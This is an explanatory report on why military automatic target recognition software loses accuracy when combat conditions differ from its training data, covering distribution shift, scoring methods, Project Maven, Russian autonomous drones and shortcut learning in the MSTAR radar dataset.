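# Why automatic target recognition fails when combat differs from its training data

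## What is automatic target recognition, and what does it mean to call it brittle?

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds objects of military interest in images from cameras, heat sensors or radar and assigns each one to a class, such as tank or truck. Armies want it because reconnaissance drones film more than analysts can watch, and because jamming can cut the link between a drone and the person who would otherwise pick out the target. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the first complete design for radar images to Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, in 1993. Engineers at that time chose by hand which features of an image to compare. Since the 2010s they have mostly trained neural networks on labelled pictures instead.

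Those networks do very well on pictures that resemble their training pictures, but often much worse on others. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, draws on dozens of interviews with drone makers and Ukrainian officials. It states the common view that ATR performs well in controlled environments but loses precision in a real war. Engineers call software with this weakness brittle. The word is usually used loosely, and defining it more precisely requires describing what the software does and how people score it.

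### From sensor to label

An electro-optical (EO) camera records the visible light that a vehicle reflects, so it depends on the sun, the moon or a lamp. An infrared (IR) camera records longer wavelengths. *A Tutorial on Electro-Optical/Infrared (EO/IR) Theory and Systems* (Koretsky, Nicoll and Taylor, 2013) explains that objects near room temperature radiate most strongly at about 8 to 12 micrometres. A long-wave IR camera, which covers that band, records mostly heat that the scene itself gives off, so a tank with a warm engine stands out at night. Snow, which is bright in a photograph because it reflects sunlight, also emits strongly in the infrared.

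Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) supplies its own illumination and can make images by day or night and through cloud. An aircraft or satellite sends out pulses along its flight path, and a processor combines the echoes into a single picture, which hardly resembles a photograph. Corners and flat plates return strong echoes that appear as bright points, a grainy interference called speckle covers everything, and tall objects can seem to lean towards the radar. Zhou and colleagues note that even small changes of viewing angle, such as when a vehicle turns slightly, may change which reflections dominate.

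The amount of detail in a picture also depends on distance. Koretsky and colleagues give the example of a camera with 10-micrometre detector elements behind a 100-millimetre lens. At 1,000 metres each pixel covers 10 centimetres, so a one-metre square fills 100 pixels. By the same arithmetic, it fills about 1,100 pixels at 300 metres and 25 at 2 kilometres. CSIS reports that recognition ranges in Ukraine have grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. With the same lens, the software gets only a small fraction of the detail at these longer ranges that it would get at 300 metres.

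The Lincoln Laboratory design split the work into three stages. Prescreening quickly scans the whole scene and discards areas that plainly hold no target; a typical method flags pixels much brighter than their surroundings. Discrimination examines the remaining patches more closely and rejects those that contain only clutter, the engineers' term for anything that isn't a target, such as trees and buildings. Classification then takes a small image, called a chip, around each remaining patch and assigns it a class. Many current detectors merge these steps. A single network takes the full image and outputs a set of boxes, each with a class name and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A tracker may then follow each box from frame to frame.

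Errors accumulate along the chain. If the early stages find 90% of the tanks and the classifier correctly names 90% of those, the system correctly names 81% of all the tanks. Results for classification alone come from image chips already centred on a vehicle, so they leave out any vehicles the search would have missed. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) point out in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* that finding an object takes an understanding of the whole scene, while naming it takes detail from the object itself. A change of conditions can affect the two tasks differently.

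The consequences of a wrong label depend on who receives it. ZIR is a Ukrainian kit, about the size of a bar of soap, that fits onto many kinds of strike drone. It sorts objects into classes that include tanks, artillery and infantry, but also civilian cars and minivans. According to CSIS, it locks on from 1 kilometre away. If a person checks the label first, mislabelling a minivan may waste only a few seconds of their attention. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, from 2026, describes target recognition as already routine in Ukraine, but says a typical strike by one small drone involves three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack.

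A weapon that acts on the label by itself removes that check. Under US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, a weapon counts as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further human input. The Congressional Research Service (2026) observes that such definitions depend on the operator's role, not the technology's sophistication. The same recognition network could therefore be used in a weapon with a human check or in one without. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that attacked without a human check, though it relied on a map that a human had drawn.

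Recognition is easy to confuse with lock-on, a simpler function. In lock-on, the drone stores an image of a target that an operator has chosen and follows that target even if the radio link fails. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War (2025), a US research group, judged that drones with this kind of machine vision still could not tell targets apart on their own. Lock-on compares each frame with one from moments earlier, when the light and mud were the same. Recognition depends on a training set that may be years old and come from another country, which can make it fail.

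### How a network learns, and how engineers score it

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers feed it a chip, compare its output with the label a person gave the chip, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over the whole collection many times. They never specify what a gun barrel or a track looks like, so the network can learn to rely on any pattern of pixels that helps predict the label, whether or not it belongs to the vehicle.

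The collections can be small. The standard public one for radar is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), an American set from the 1990s. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) tabulates a ten-class version whose training set has 3,671 image chips of just 14 individual vehicles. The chips in the "T-62" class all show the same Soviet T-62 tank, viewed from different sides to cover it all the way around.

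The simplest score is accuracy, the share of answers that are right. It means little without the chance level, the accuracy of blind guessing. With ten equally common classes, chance is 10%. In MSTAR's test set, however, 587 of the 3,203 chips show the BMP-2, an infantry fighting vehicle, so a program that always answered "BMP-2" would score 18%.

Accuracy suits a classifier that must assign every image chip to a class, but a detector searching a landscape needs other measures. Recall is the share of real targets that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are real targets. The false-alarm rate, as Zhou and colleagues define it, is the share of non-targets that the detector wrongly reports as targets.

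Research on detectors usually reports mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100. Precision and recall depend on the confidence threshold. An engineer who accepts only boxes scored above 0.9 will typically get high precision and low recall, while accepting boxes down to 0.2 finds more targets but also produces more false detections. Average precision is the precision for one class averaged over the different levels of recall, and mAP is the mean of that over all classes. A predicted box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true box enough, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Some papers require a ratio of 0.5, while others average over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so two mAP figures are comparable only if they use the same rule. A fielded system runs at one confidence threshold, whereas mAP averages over many.

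### Distribution shift

Each training example pairs an image x with its true label y, drawn from a joint distribution p(x, y) that gives the probability of each combination of image and label. The data in use come from another distribution, q(x, y). Training makes the average error small under p. Developers often check the result on images held back from the same collection, so the check also measures error under p. The score carries over to the field only if q equals p, which engineers call the closed-world assumption (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*). Any difference between p and q is a distribution shift. Hofmeijer and colleagues consider military work especially exposed to it because large, representative datasets are often too expensive or impossible to collect.

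The joint distribution can be written as p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) or as p(x, y) = p(x | y) p(y), where the bar means "given". *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) describes the standard kinds of shift, each of which changes one factor in one of these products and keeps the other fixed.

Suppose the developers photographed tanks on a dry training ground in summer, and the same tanks now stand in snow under netting. The images have changed, so q(x) differs from p(x), but the correct label for any given image has not, so q(y | x) = p(y | x). Statisticians call this covariate shift. It can still cause errors because the network has only learned an approximation that fits the training images, and training does little to constrain what it computes for images unlike them.

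The mix of objects can also change while each type of object looks the same, so q(y) differs from p(y) but q(x | y) = p(x | y). This is called label shift or prior probability shift. Suppose a detector with a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1% is run on 100,000 candidate objects, first from a set with many tanks and then from a stretch of countryside with very few.

| | 1 candidate in 10 is a tank | 1 candidate in 1,000 is a tank |
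| --- | --- | --- |
| Tanks present | 10,000 | 100 |
| Other objects | 90,000 | 99,900 |
| Tanks found | 9,500 | 95 |
| False alarms | 900 | 999 |
| Precision | 91% | 9% |
| Accuracy | 98.6% | 99.0% |

The detector is unchanged, but in the countryside about ten of every eleven alarms are false. Its accuracy still rises slightly because it correctly ignores nearly all the candidates, and a detector that never reported a tank would be 99.9% accurate.

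In principle, engineers can correct for this without retraining if they know the new mix of classes. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an image shows a tank is proportional to how well the image fits a tank multiplied by how common tanks are. Engineers can therefore multiply the network's score for each class by q(y)/p(y), the class's frequency in the new mix divided by its frequency in training, and then normalise the scores again. The difficulty is knowing the new mix. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) treats estimating it as the main problem, and has to assume that members of each class look as they did in training. Where tanks are rarer than in training, rescaling mostly makes the system less likely to report one, which raises precision but lowers recall.

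Then there is the burnt-out tank. Early in a campaign a commander wants every tank in a field reported. Months later the same field may hold only a hulk, and a strike on it wastes a munition. The picture can be the same and the right answer different: q(y | x) differs from p(y | x) while q(x) = p(x). This is concept shift. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) offers a civilian parallel, a patchy pattern on chest X-rays that doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 afterwards. More pictures with the old labels will not help, since the labels themselves are out of date. A different sensor might. CSIS describes a thermal camera on the Skydio X10D, an American drone, with which operators can judge whether a vehicle was recently active or stands abandoned. (Seen from close up, a burnt hull also looks different, so real wrecks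 usually mix concept shift with changed appearance.)

War also brings objects that are not on the label list. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi north of Kharkiv, Ukrainian forces attacked with dozens of uncrewed ground vehicles and small drones, and no infantry. Some of the ground vehicles carried machine guns. A network whose only classes are tank, truck and infantryman has no correct label for such a robot, but an ordinary classifier will still assign it one of the three. Researchers have not settled on a name for this problem. Hodge and colleagues illustrate label shift with a newly added class, while *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) includes unseen classes under feature shift, its term for covariate shift. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) uses "semantic shift", and adds that new classes are generally harder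 to detect when they resemble the known ones. A new model of tank should therefore be harder to recognize as new than a robot. The broader term out-of-distribution (OOD) describes any input of a kind that the training data did not cover, such as an unknown vehicle or an unfamiliar scene.

All these definitions are idealisations, because most of them hold something fixed. In a winter offensive, snow changes the images in the same weeks that wrecks accumulate and new equipment arrives. A correction that assumes only one of these changes, such as rescaling for a new mix of objects, is then no longer justified.

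### Standard and extended operating conditions

ATR engineers use "operating conditions" to mean the state of the target, its surroundings and the sensor at the moment of imaging. Conditions close to those of the training data are "standard", and others are "extended". In MSTAR's usual standard test, the depression angle (how far below the horizontal the radar points) is 17 degrees for the training chips and 15 degrees for the test chips. Extended tests use depression angles of up to 45 degrees, change the position of a vehicle's moving parts, substitute another variant of it, or hide part of it from view.

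Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf counted more than 17 versions of the standard test in the literature and more than 33 of the extended one, so a claim that a network is robust under extended conditions is hard to interpret unless the version is specified. The extended tests also keep to the same ten classes and test changes in appearance, so a network could pass all of them and still be unable to handle a vehicle outside those classes.

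### Brittleness

Automatic target recognition is brittle when it suffers a large loss of accuracy from a change that a trained human would barely notice or would allow for. Some loss of accuracy in bad conditions is not the software's fault, because a person looking at the same image would fail too. For example, fog scatters light and washes out the contrast between a vehicle and its background, and at long enough range a tank is only a handful of pixels.

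A model can fail because of changes that people barely notice or can easily allow for. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, warns that a little extra sensor noise, perhaps invisible to the eye, can confuse a model. It also gives the example of a model with no training data from below freezing, which will not be accurate at those temperatures. A soldier who has only ever seen tanks in summer will generally recognise one in the snow. People can also allow for a change in how common targets are. An analyst who knows that the enemy has no armour nearby will check a tank-shaped shed more carefully, while a detector applies the same threshold until somebody resets it. Deliberate attacks, in which an opponent crafts an input or tampers with training data to force an error, are a different subject, since a brittle model can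 fail even when no opponent knows it exists.

Human performance is harder to use as a benchmark for radar. Zhou and colleagues describe SAR images as inherently difficult to interpret by eye, and most people could not tell a tank from a truck in one under either standard or extended conditions. The fair comparison is with a professional radar image analyst, who expects the bright points to move when the viewing angle changes.

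## What failures have been documented in trials and in war?

Few failures of automatic target recognition outside the laboratory are public, and most of the public accounts come from a single official, reporter or team of investigators. A case is good evidence of brittleness if the software gave a wrong answer because conditions differed from its training data, and if a trained person would have coped. No public case establishes all of this, but an American test from 2021 and some figures for the Pentagon's Project Maven come closest. The Russian drone strikes that have drawn the most attention are weaker evidence, because nobody has published what the drones' software recognised just before impact.

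### The Air Force missile test

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force, described a recent test of an experimental target recognition program. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports his remarks. The program did well at first, when the sensor viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. "It actually was accurate maybe about 25 percent of the time," Simpson said.

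The program's confidence worried Simpson more than its accuracy. He said it "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time", which could mean that its average confidence score was 0.9 or that nine in ten answers passed some threshold. Either way, an operator who relied on the score would have trusted answers that were mostly wrong. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

This is the closest public example to a clean demonstration of distribution shift, because the software stayed the same and its accuracy collapsed on new data. But the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from the angle. Simpson also didn't give the name of the programme, the number of images or the exact score under the easier conditions. The 25% is hard to interpret without knowing the number of classes, since it would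 be no better than chance with four equally common classes but well above chance with twenty. He gave no score for human analysts on the same overhead images either, though they would probably cope with a change of viewpoint.

Simpson described a trial, not combat, and Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) reported it as a test that December. More than four years later, Livingstone (2026) slightly exaggerated the story in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, writing that the program had scored 25% "in real conditions". Air Force Times also carried the article.

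### Project Maven

Project Maven is the Pentagon's main effort to apply AI to military intelligence. It began in 2017 with models that searched drone video for people and vehicles, and later expanded to satellite images. The name also refers to the Maven Smart System, a map-based targeting platform built by the data company Palantir. The platform displays the recognition models' detections along with many other kinds of intelligence, so an error attributed to "Maven" isn't necessarily a recognition error.

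Much of what is known about the early models comes from *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson. Kraus's review of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026), reports that special operations troops in Somalia found the first version useless and disconnected it. They later found some uses for it, although more than half of its detections were still wrong. According to another review, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), the software also labelled clouds as flying school buses and, in Afghanistan in 2018, trees as people and rocks as buildings. These recognition errors may be due more to immature models than to differences between combat and training data, since neither review gives the models' accuracy on familiar footage from the same period.

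*Point, click, destroy* reports that models succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan but only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where the background was dense jungle instead of dry, yellowish earth. A drop like this is what one would expect from covariate shift, since the targets were still people but their surroundings were very different. However, jungle also hides people from human eyes, and the review doesn't report how success was scored or how well analysts did on the Philippine footage.

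The most quoted Maven figures come from a 2024 report by Bloomberg, and later articles disagree about what they measured. York (2024) repeated them in *NYT* that April, writing that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, or 30% in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* gives the same 84% and 60%, but for identifying "objects" in tests that compared Maven with analysts who worked with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Livingstone writes that Maven's figure fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, while Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) ties that drop to desert terrain such as western Iraq. The desert version is probably garbled, because *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* notes that Maven's training data emphasised deserts, and *Point, click, destroy* independently mentions trouble with Ukrainian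 snow, as well as with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off.

If the numbers are right, the software of that time did worse than analysts overall and much worse in snow than in better conditions. None of these accounts gives a human score for snow alone, so we can't tell whether snow hurt the software's performance more than people's. Snow can hide part of a vehicle as well as make its surroundings unfamiliar, and no model can recover detail that is missing from the image.

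A figure of 60% also leaves out false alarms. *Point, click, destroy* reports that long after its deployment in Ukraine, Maven still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, a district 10 kilometres by 10 would yield 1,000 of them. Suppose the district held 50 tanks and the software found 60% of them. An analyst would then have 30 real tanks to pick out of 1,030 detections, a precision of about 3%. (The example combines figures that may come from different versions of the software, so it gives only a rough idea of the burden.)

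Maven was still useful in Ukraine. Kraus recounts that by May 2022, after some early technical trouble, the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently sending Ukrainian forces "points of interest", a euphemism for possible targets. On some days it sent 70, and on the busiest day 267. The *New York Times* account that York summarises called the results mixed, and described a struggle to get "21st-century data into 19th-century trenches". *Point, click, destroy* says that in 2021 and 2022 Maven's team cut more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for use in Ukraine, so evidently a model that had worked elsewhere couldn't be assumed to work there.

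The 2024 figures are now dated, and officials have since talked mostly about speed. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's imagery work, told a conference that one targeting cell had cut its work from hours to minutes in an exercise (Breaking Defense, 2025). CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* credits the platform with helping the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran. It describes analysts checking the AI's labels but gives no error rate for the labels or the checks.

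In *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, NGA says its models tell objects from non-objects "with high accuracy", which is hard to compare with a figure like 60%. The agency probably has better numbers internally. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that NGA has set formal criteria for accuracy and reliability and has accredited two models, one of them from Maven. Maven's recognition has very likely improved since 2024, but no public evidence shows by how much, or whether the improvement holds in an unfamiliar country.

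In March 2026, Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone manufacturer Aero Center, told Livingstone that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because "they are all still camouflaged". He thought it worked well in large offensives, when vehicles are in the open. He was describing drones at the Ukrainian front, not Maven, and gave no test results.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American Tomahawk missile struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials said at least 168 people were killed, over 100 of them children under 12. Members of Congress asked whether Maven had picked the school as a target, and the strike often comes up in arguments about military AI.

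The published findings point to an outdated database. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese report that relays American press accounts of the Pentagon's inquiry, says the US military had listed the site of the Iranian primary school as a military facility years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed and recorded the change in 2019, but in a system not linked to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data.

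The Minab case resembles the burnt-out tank because the right label for the place had changed and the old one stayed in use. People relied on software to catch the error, and it did not. But nothing in these findings suggests that a recognition model classified an image of the school as a naval base, so Minab shouldn't be listed as an ATR failure unless further evidence appears.

### Russian drones that choose their own targets

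On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. The main account is Kramer (2026), *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, which draws on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. According to their reconstruction, the operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular station and choose its exact target there by itself. That target was "most likely" propane tanks, which its software had been trained to recognise.

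Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the evidence that the drone was autonomous. It flew in a group of about six drones, which transmitted no radio signals and had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small commercial computers capable of running a recognition network. Ukrainian officials said the module's storage was not encrypted, so they could inspect its terrain images and the code that specified its target types. Meduza also points out that the photographs published with Kramer's account show two other drones, not the one that killed the three civilians.

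This evidence makes a fairly good case that the drone flew without a pilot, but a much weaker one for why it crashed where it did. Kramer writes that it hit a wall on its way to the station. The Insider, summarising the same reporting, says that it failed to manoeuvre around a building nearby. If so, the steering failed to keep the drone clear of an obstacle, and the recognition network may have located the propane tanks correctly or may not yet have had them in view. A recognition error is also possible, for example if the network mistook part of the building for a tank. A log of the network's detections in the last few seconds could settle this, but the published descriptions of the module's contents cover only terrain images and code.

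Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that the drone had been "trained in virtual reality" to track specific objects. A network that learned propane tanks from computer-generated scenes would have to recognize real ones in different light and against different backgrounds. That makes a recognition error plausible, but it isn't evidence that one happened. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) repeats the account without adding an independent investigation.

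The drone belonged to the Molniya family, cheap aircraft made of foam and plywood. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes the mass-produced versions as having only lock-on, which follows a moving, high-contrast patch without classifying it. If the Ukrainian findings are right, the Zaporizhzhia drones carried a system meant to do more than lock-on, which Kramer describes as experimental.

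Another Russian drone, the V2U, has reportedly attacked groups of people. CSIS describes a May 2025 case in which seven V2Us detected a concentration of vehicles and civilians, left their planned route, circled, and attacked together. It says the drones reportedly run YOLOv5, a widely available detection network. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) lists Ukrainian press articles from September 2025 about attacks on crowds, including one at a market. The entry's summary is AI-generated, and several headlines cite the same commentator, known as Flash, so the articles are not independent confirmations.

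Treating these attacks as recognition failures presents two difficulties. The first is that the software may not have chosen the targets. CSIS notes that V2Us recovered in June and July 2025 still had mobile-phone modems, which indicates that they relied at least partly on an operator, and that drones without modems turned up only in October and November. An operator could therefore have redirected the seven drones in May, although CSIS reads their behaviour as autonomous. The Institute for the Study of War expressed its doubts about such drones the following month.

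It is also unclear what the developers intended the software to find. Suppose the software did choose the target. If its developers had trained it to find soldiers and it mistook shoppers for soldiers, that would be a recognition error, possibly caused by shift. But if they had trained it to find people or parked vehicles of any kind, it found what they intended, and the harm came from their choice of target classes. Nobody outside the programme has published the class list or the training images. The same question applies to Zaporizhzhia, where local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been deliberately aiming at pumps and propane tanks. If they were right, a perfectly accurate network would have made that attack more destructive.

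### An older error, from written rules

Weapons software misclassified targets before it used neural networks. On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing its crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The Patriot's software classified aircraft by rules engineers had written, not by patterns learned from pictures. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) says the inquiry found faults in the identification logic, the procedures and the equipment.

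Three kinds of fault were involved, so the classification rules were only part of the cause. The precedent is still relevant because written rules also depend on assumptions about what will be in the sky. Small Wars Journal reports that targeting systems designed around Cold War threats struggled in 2003 with captured equipment and non-NATO vehicles. An engineer can read and rewrite a faulty rule, but a trained network has no single line that an inquiry could identify as the fault.

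### Do machines only need to beat humans?

Supporters of ATR argue that it should be judged against people, who also misidentify targets. One senior member of the Maven team told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken a shot he had seen in 2011, when American forces fired on their own side. "The machine can't be worse than a human," he said. Another blamed the delay in fielding Maven for the deaths of ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, in an American drone strike made without it. Kramer reports a more general argument that a weapon with even an imperfect ability to check its target may be safer than an artillery shell, which cannot check its target at all.

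Some evidence supports the argument. *Point, click, destroy* describes preparations for a drone strike, during which an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, the software detected the man in less than a second. Kraus mentions a raid in which an algorithm spotted someone hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. CSIS's study of Ukraine's drones reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from about 10–20% to 70–80%. Most of that gain comes from flying without a radio link or a skilled pilot, so it is weak evidence that the software can identify objects.

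In 2021 General Mike Murray, who led US Army Futures Command, said he couldn't imagine a system with the right training data failing to score above 90% on the picture cards that tank gunners use to learn vehicles. Jatho and Kroll (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that software may well beat gunners on the cards without being better at their job. People cope far better than software does with dirt on the lens, electrical noise or missing parts of an image. A network trained on one of these distortions can match people on it, but doesn't get better at handling the others. Jatho and Kroll also cite research in which networks lost accuracy on new images from the same source as their test set, while people did not.

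They imagine a system that scores 98% on a test where a trained human scores 88%, and ask whether the better average helps an operator in one particular situation. A hypothetical calculation shows why it might not. Suppose the system is right 99.9% of the time in familiar conditions and 25% of the time in unfamiliar ones, the same accuracy as Simpson's program. It would score 98% on a test where one image in 40 is unfamiliar, but about 62% in a real campaign where half are. If the human stays at 88%, the human does better once more than about 16% of the images are unfamiliar. Real people would also lose some accuracy, so the true crossing point would be higher, but the human could still outperform the system in the field.

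Average error rates also hide how errors cluster. A fault in a model would recur on every machine that runs it, according to Small Wars Journal, whereas two tired gunners will often make different mistakes. A human check helps only if the person has time and reason to disagree. One officer described to Manson how he approved Maven's detections in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." People working with machines also make errors that neither would make alone. Jatho and Kroll cite the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Its combat system had reassigned the airliner's old tracking number to a distant fighter. When someone asked about that number, the operator correctly answered that it was a descending fighter, and the ship fired at the airliner.

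"Better than a human" is a reasonable standard if the human and the machine face the same unfamiliar conditions and the test also covers them working together. In the only numerical comparison in this record, reported by Bloomberg, humans scored 84% and the machine 60%. The comparison is more than two years old, which is a long time in this field.

### Why so little is known

Secrecy accounts for much of the gap. Kraus notes that Maven has for years been exempt from reporters' requests under the US Freedom of Information Act and that its budget is classified. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported that members of Congress were still demanding the Pentagon's findings in July 2026, more than four months after the Minab strike. Armies have an understandable reason to hide the conditions in which their software fails,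 since an enemy could seek them out, but this secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking claims of success.

The military sometimes doesn't know whether AI helped to select a target. In February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said that computer vision had helped to find them. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq. When Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that it was used in the targeting, then said there was "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the technology officer had described. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American civilian harm assessments and found that they did not examine the technology used to choose targets. Livingstone cites a report that Central Command's casualty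 assessment team shrank from ten people to one.

A strike also destroys evidence, because the explosion can wreck the computer that chose the target. The best-preserved specimens are therefore drones that failed to detonate, and they may not be typical. A Small Wars Journal article recommends that contracts require tamper-proof logs of sensor recordings and model inputs. A drone that sends no data back would have to store its log in a part that survives the blast.

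Even with a complete log, investigators would need to know what was really there. In a trial, engineers can score the software against the ground truth, a record of where the vehicles were parked. After a strike, there may be only burnt metal behind enemy lines, and the attacker's best evidence may be the same video that the software misread. False alarms come to light mainly when civilians or friendly troops die and someone investigates. A missed tank is even harder to discover, because nobody learns of the error unless a person happens to spot the tank in the same footage.

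## Do recognition networks learn the vehicle or its background?

In an old story, an army trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network classified every photograph correctly, including those the researchers had held back from training, but it did no better than guessing on a new batch. Someone eventually noticed that the photographer had taken all the tank pictures on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather rather than the tanks.

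The experiment in the tank story probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online investigation, collects versions that differ on the decade, the country, and whether the network picked up on the weather, the time of day or how the film was developed. None of them can be traced to a report of the experiment. In the earliest printed version in the collection, from 1992, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus call the story a "legend", but Hubert left that word out when he retold it in a book the same year.

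The most likely origin of the tank story is a question from an audience. *machine learning and unintended consequences*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes an email in which the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier on a network that could detect tanks. Fredkin had stood up and suggested that the network was only telling a bright picture from a dim one. There is no record that anyone checked. The speakers may have been Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who built a tank detector for the US Army in the early 1960s. A report from their project describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness, so their network may not have been able to make this mistake.

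*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* also argues that the moral is exaggerated. Modern networks usually train on varied images, often with random changes of brightness, and researchers can check which pixels affect a network's answer. A network moved from one photograph collection to another typically loses some but not all of its accuracy. In one 2011 experiment, a car classifier's accuracy fell from 57% to 36%. The essay recommends citing real cases instead of repeating the fable. Radar target recognition has one, which specialists have known about since 2004.

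### How a shortcut forms

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of the object. Training reinforces shortcuts as readily as other cues, and an easy shortcut can keep the network from fully learning a harder cue. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability p. With the usual measure of error, −log p, training pushes up the score of the correct class in proportion to 1 − p. If the ground around a vehicle already raises p to 0.99, then 1 − p is 0.01, compared with 0.5 when p is 0.5, so the image does fifty times less to teach the network what the vehicle looks like.

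A test on images from the same collection won't reveal the problem, because the shortcut works there too. Classifiers also use shortcuts in ordinary photographs. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* mentions an older type of classifier that recognised horses by a copyright watermark, and a neural network that may have recognised aeroplanes partly by the sky behind them.

### The grass in MSTAR

The MSTAR radar collection contains ten types of vehicle: two tanks, four armoured personnel carriers, a rocket launcher, an air defence unit, a truck and a bulldozer. An aircraft imaged them at a resolution of 30 centimetres using X-band radar, which has a wavelength of about three centimetres. In the standard test, the training and test images were taken at depression angles only two degrees apart, and networks now classify about 99% of the test images correctly. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*,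 estimate that more than half of all studies of radar target recognition still use this collection.

All the vehicles stood on flat grass, mostly at one location, but the background could still differ between vehicles because the height, density and water content of grass all affect its radar echo. Eight of the ten classes contain only one vehicle. If each vehicle stayed on its own patch while the aircraft flew past at both angles, the patch would identify the class almost as well as the vehicle does, in both the training and test chips. This is the most natural explanation, but it is partly a guess because, as Shaya (2026) points out in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, the collection details that might explain the pattern are not public.

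Shaya credits Schumacher and Rosenbach in 2004 and Schumacher and Schiller in 2005 with discovering that several recognition methods scored well by exploiting clutter that the training and test images shared. They warned against extrapolating MSTAR results to real conditions. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues trained a network on clutter alone, and it identified the correct class more than 40% of the time, four times the rate of blind guessing. The same year, Heiligers and Huizing highlighted the pixels that most influenced each answer from a network with 97.6% accuracy. For six of the ten classes, those pixels were in the clutter.

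In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues blacked out parts of the test chips to measure how much each part contributed. They divided every chip into the target, its radar shadow (the dark area behind it that the pulses cannot reach) and the surrounding clutter (grass). Their network scored 98% on complete chips, 27% without the target and 33% without the clutter, so removing the clutter lowered the score almost as much as removing the target.

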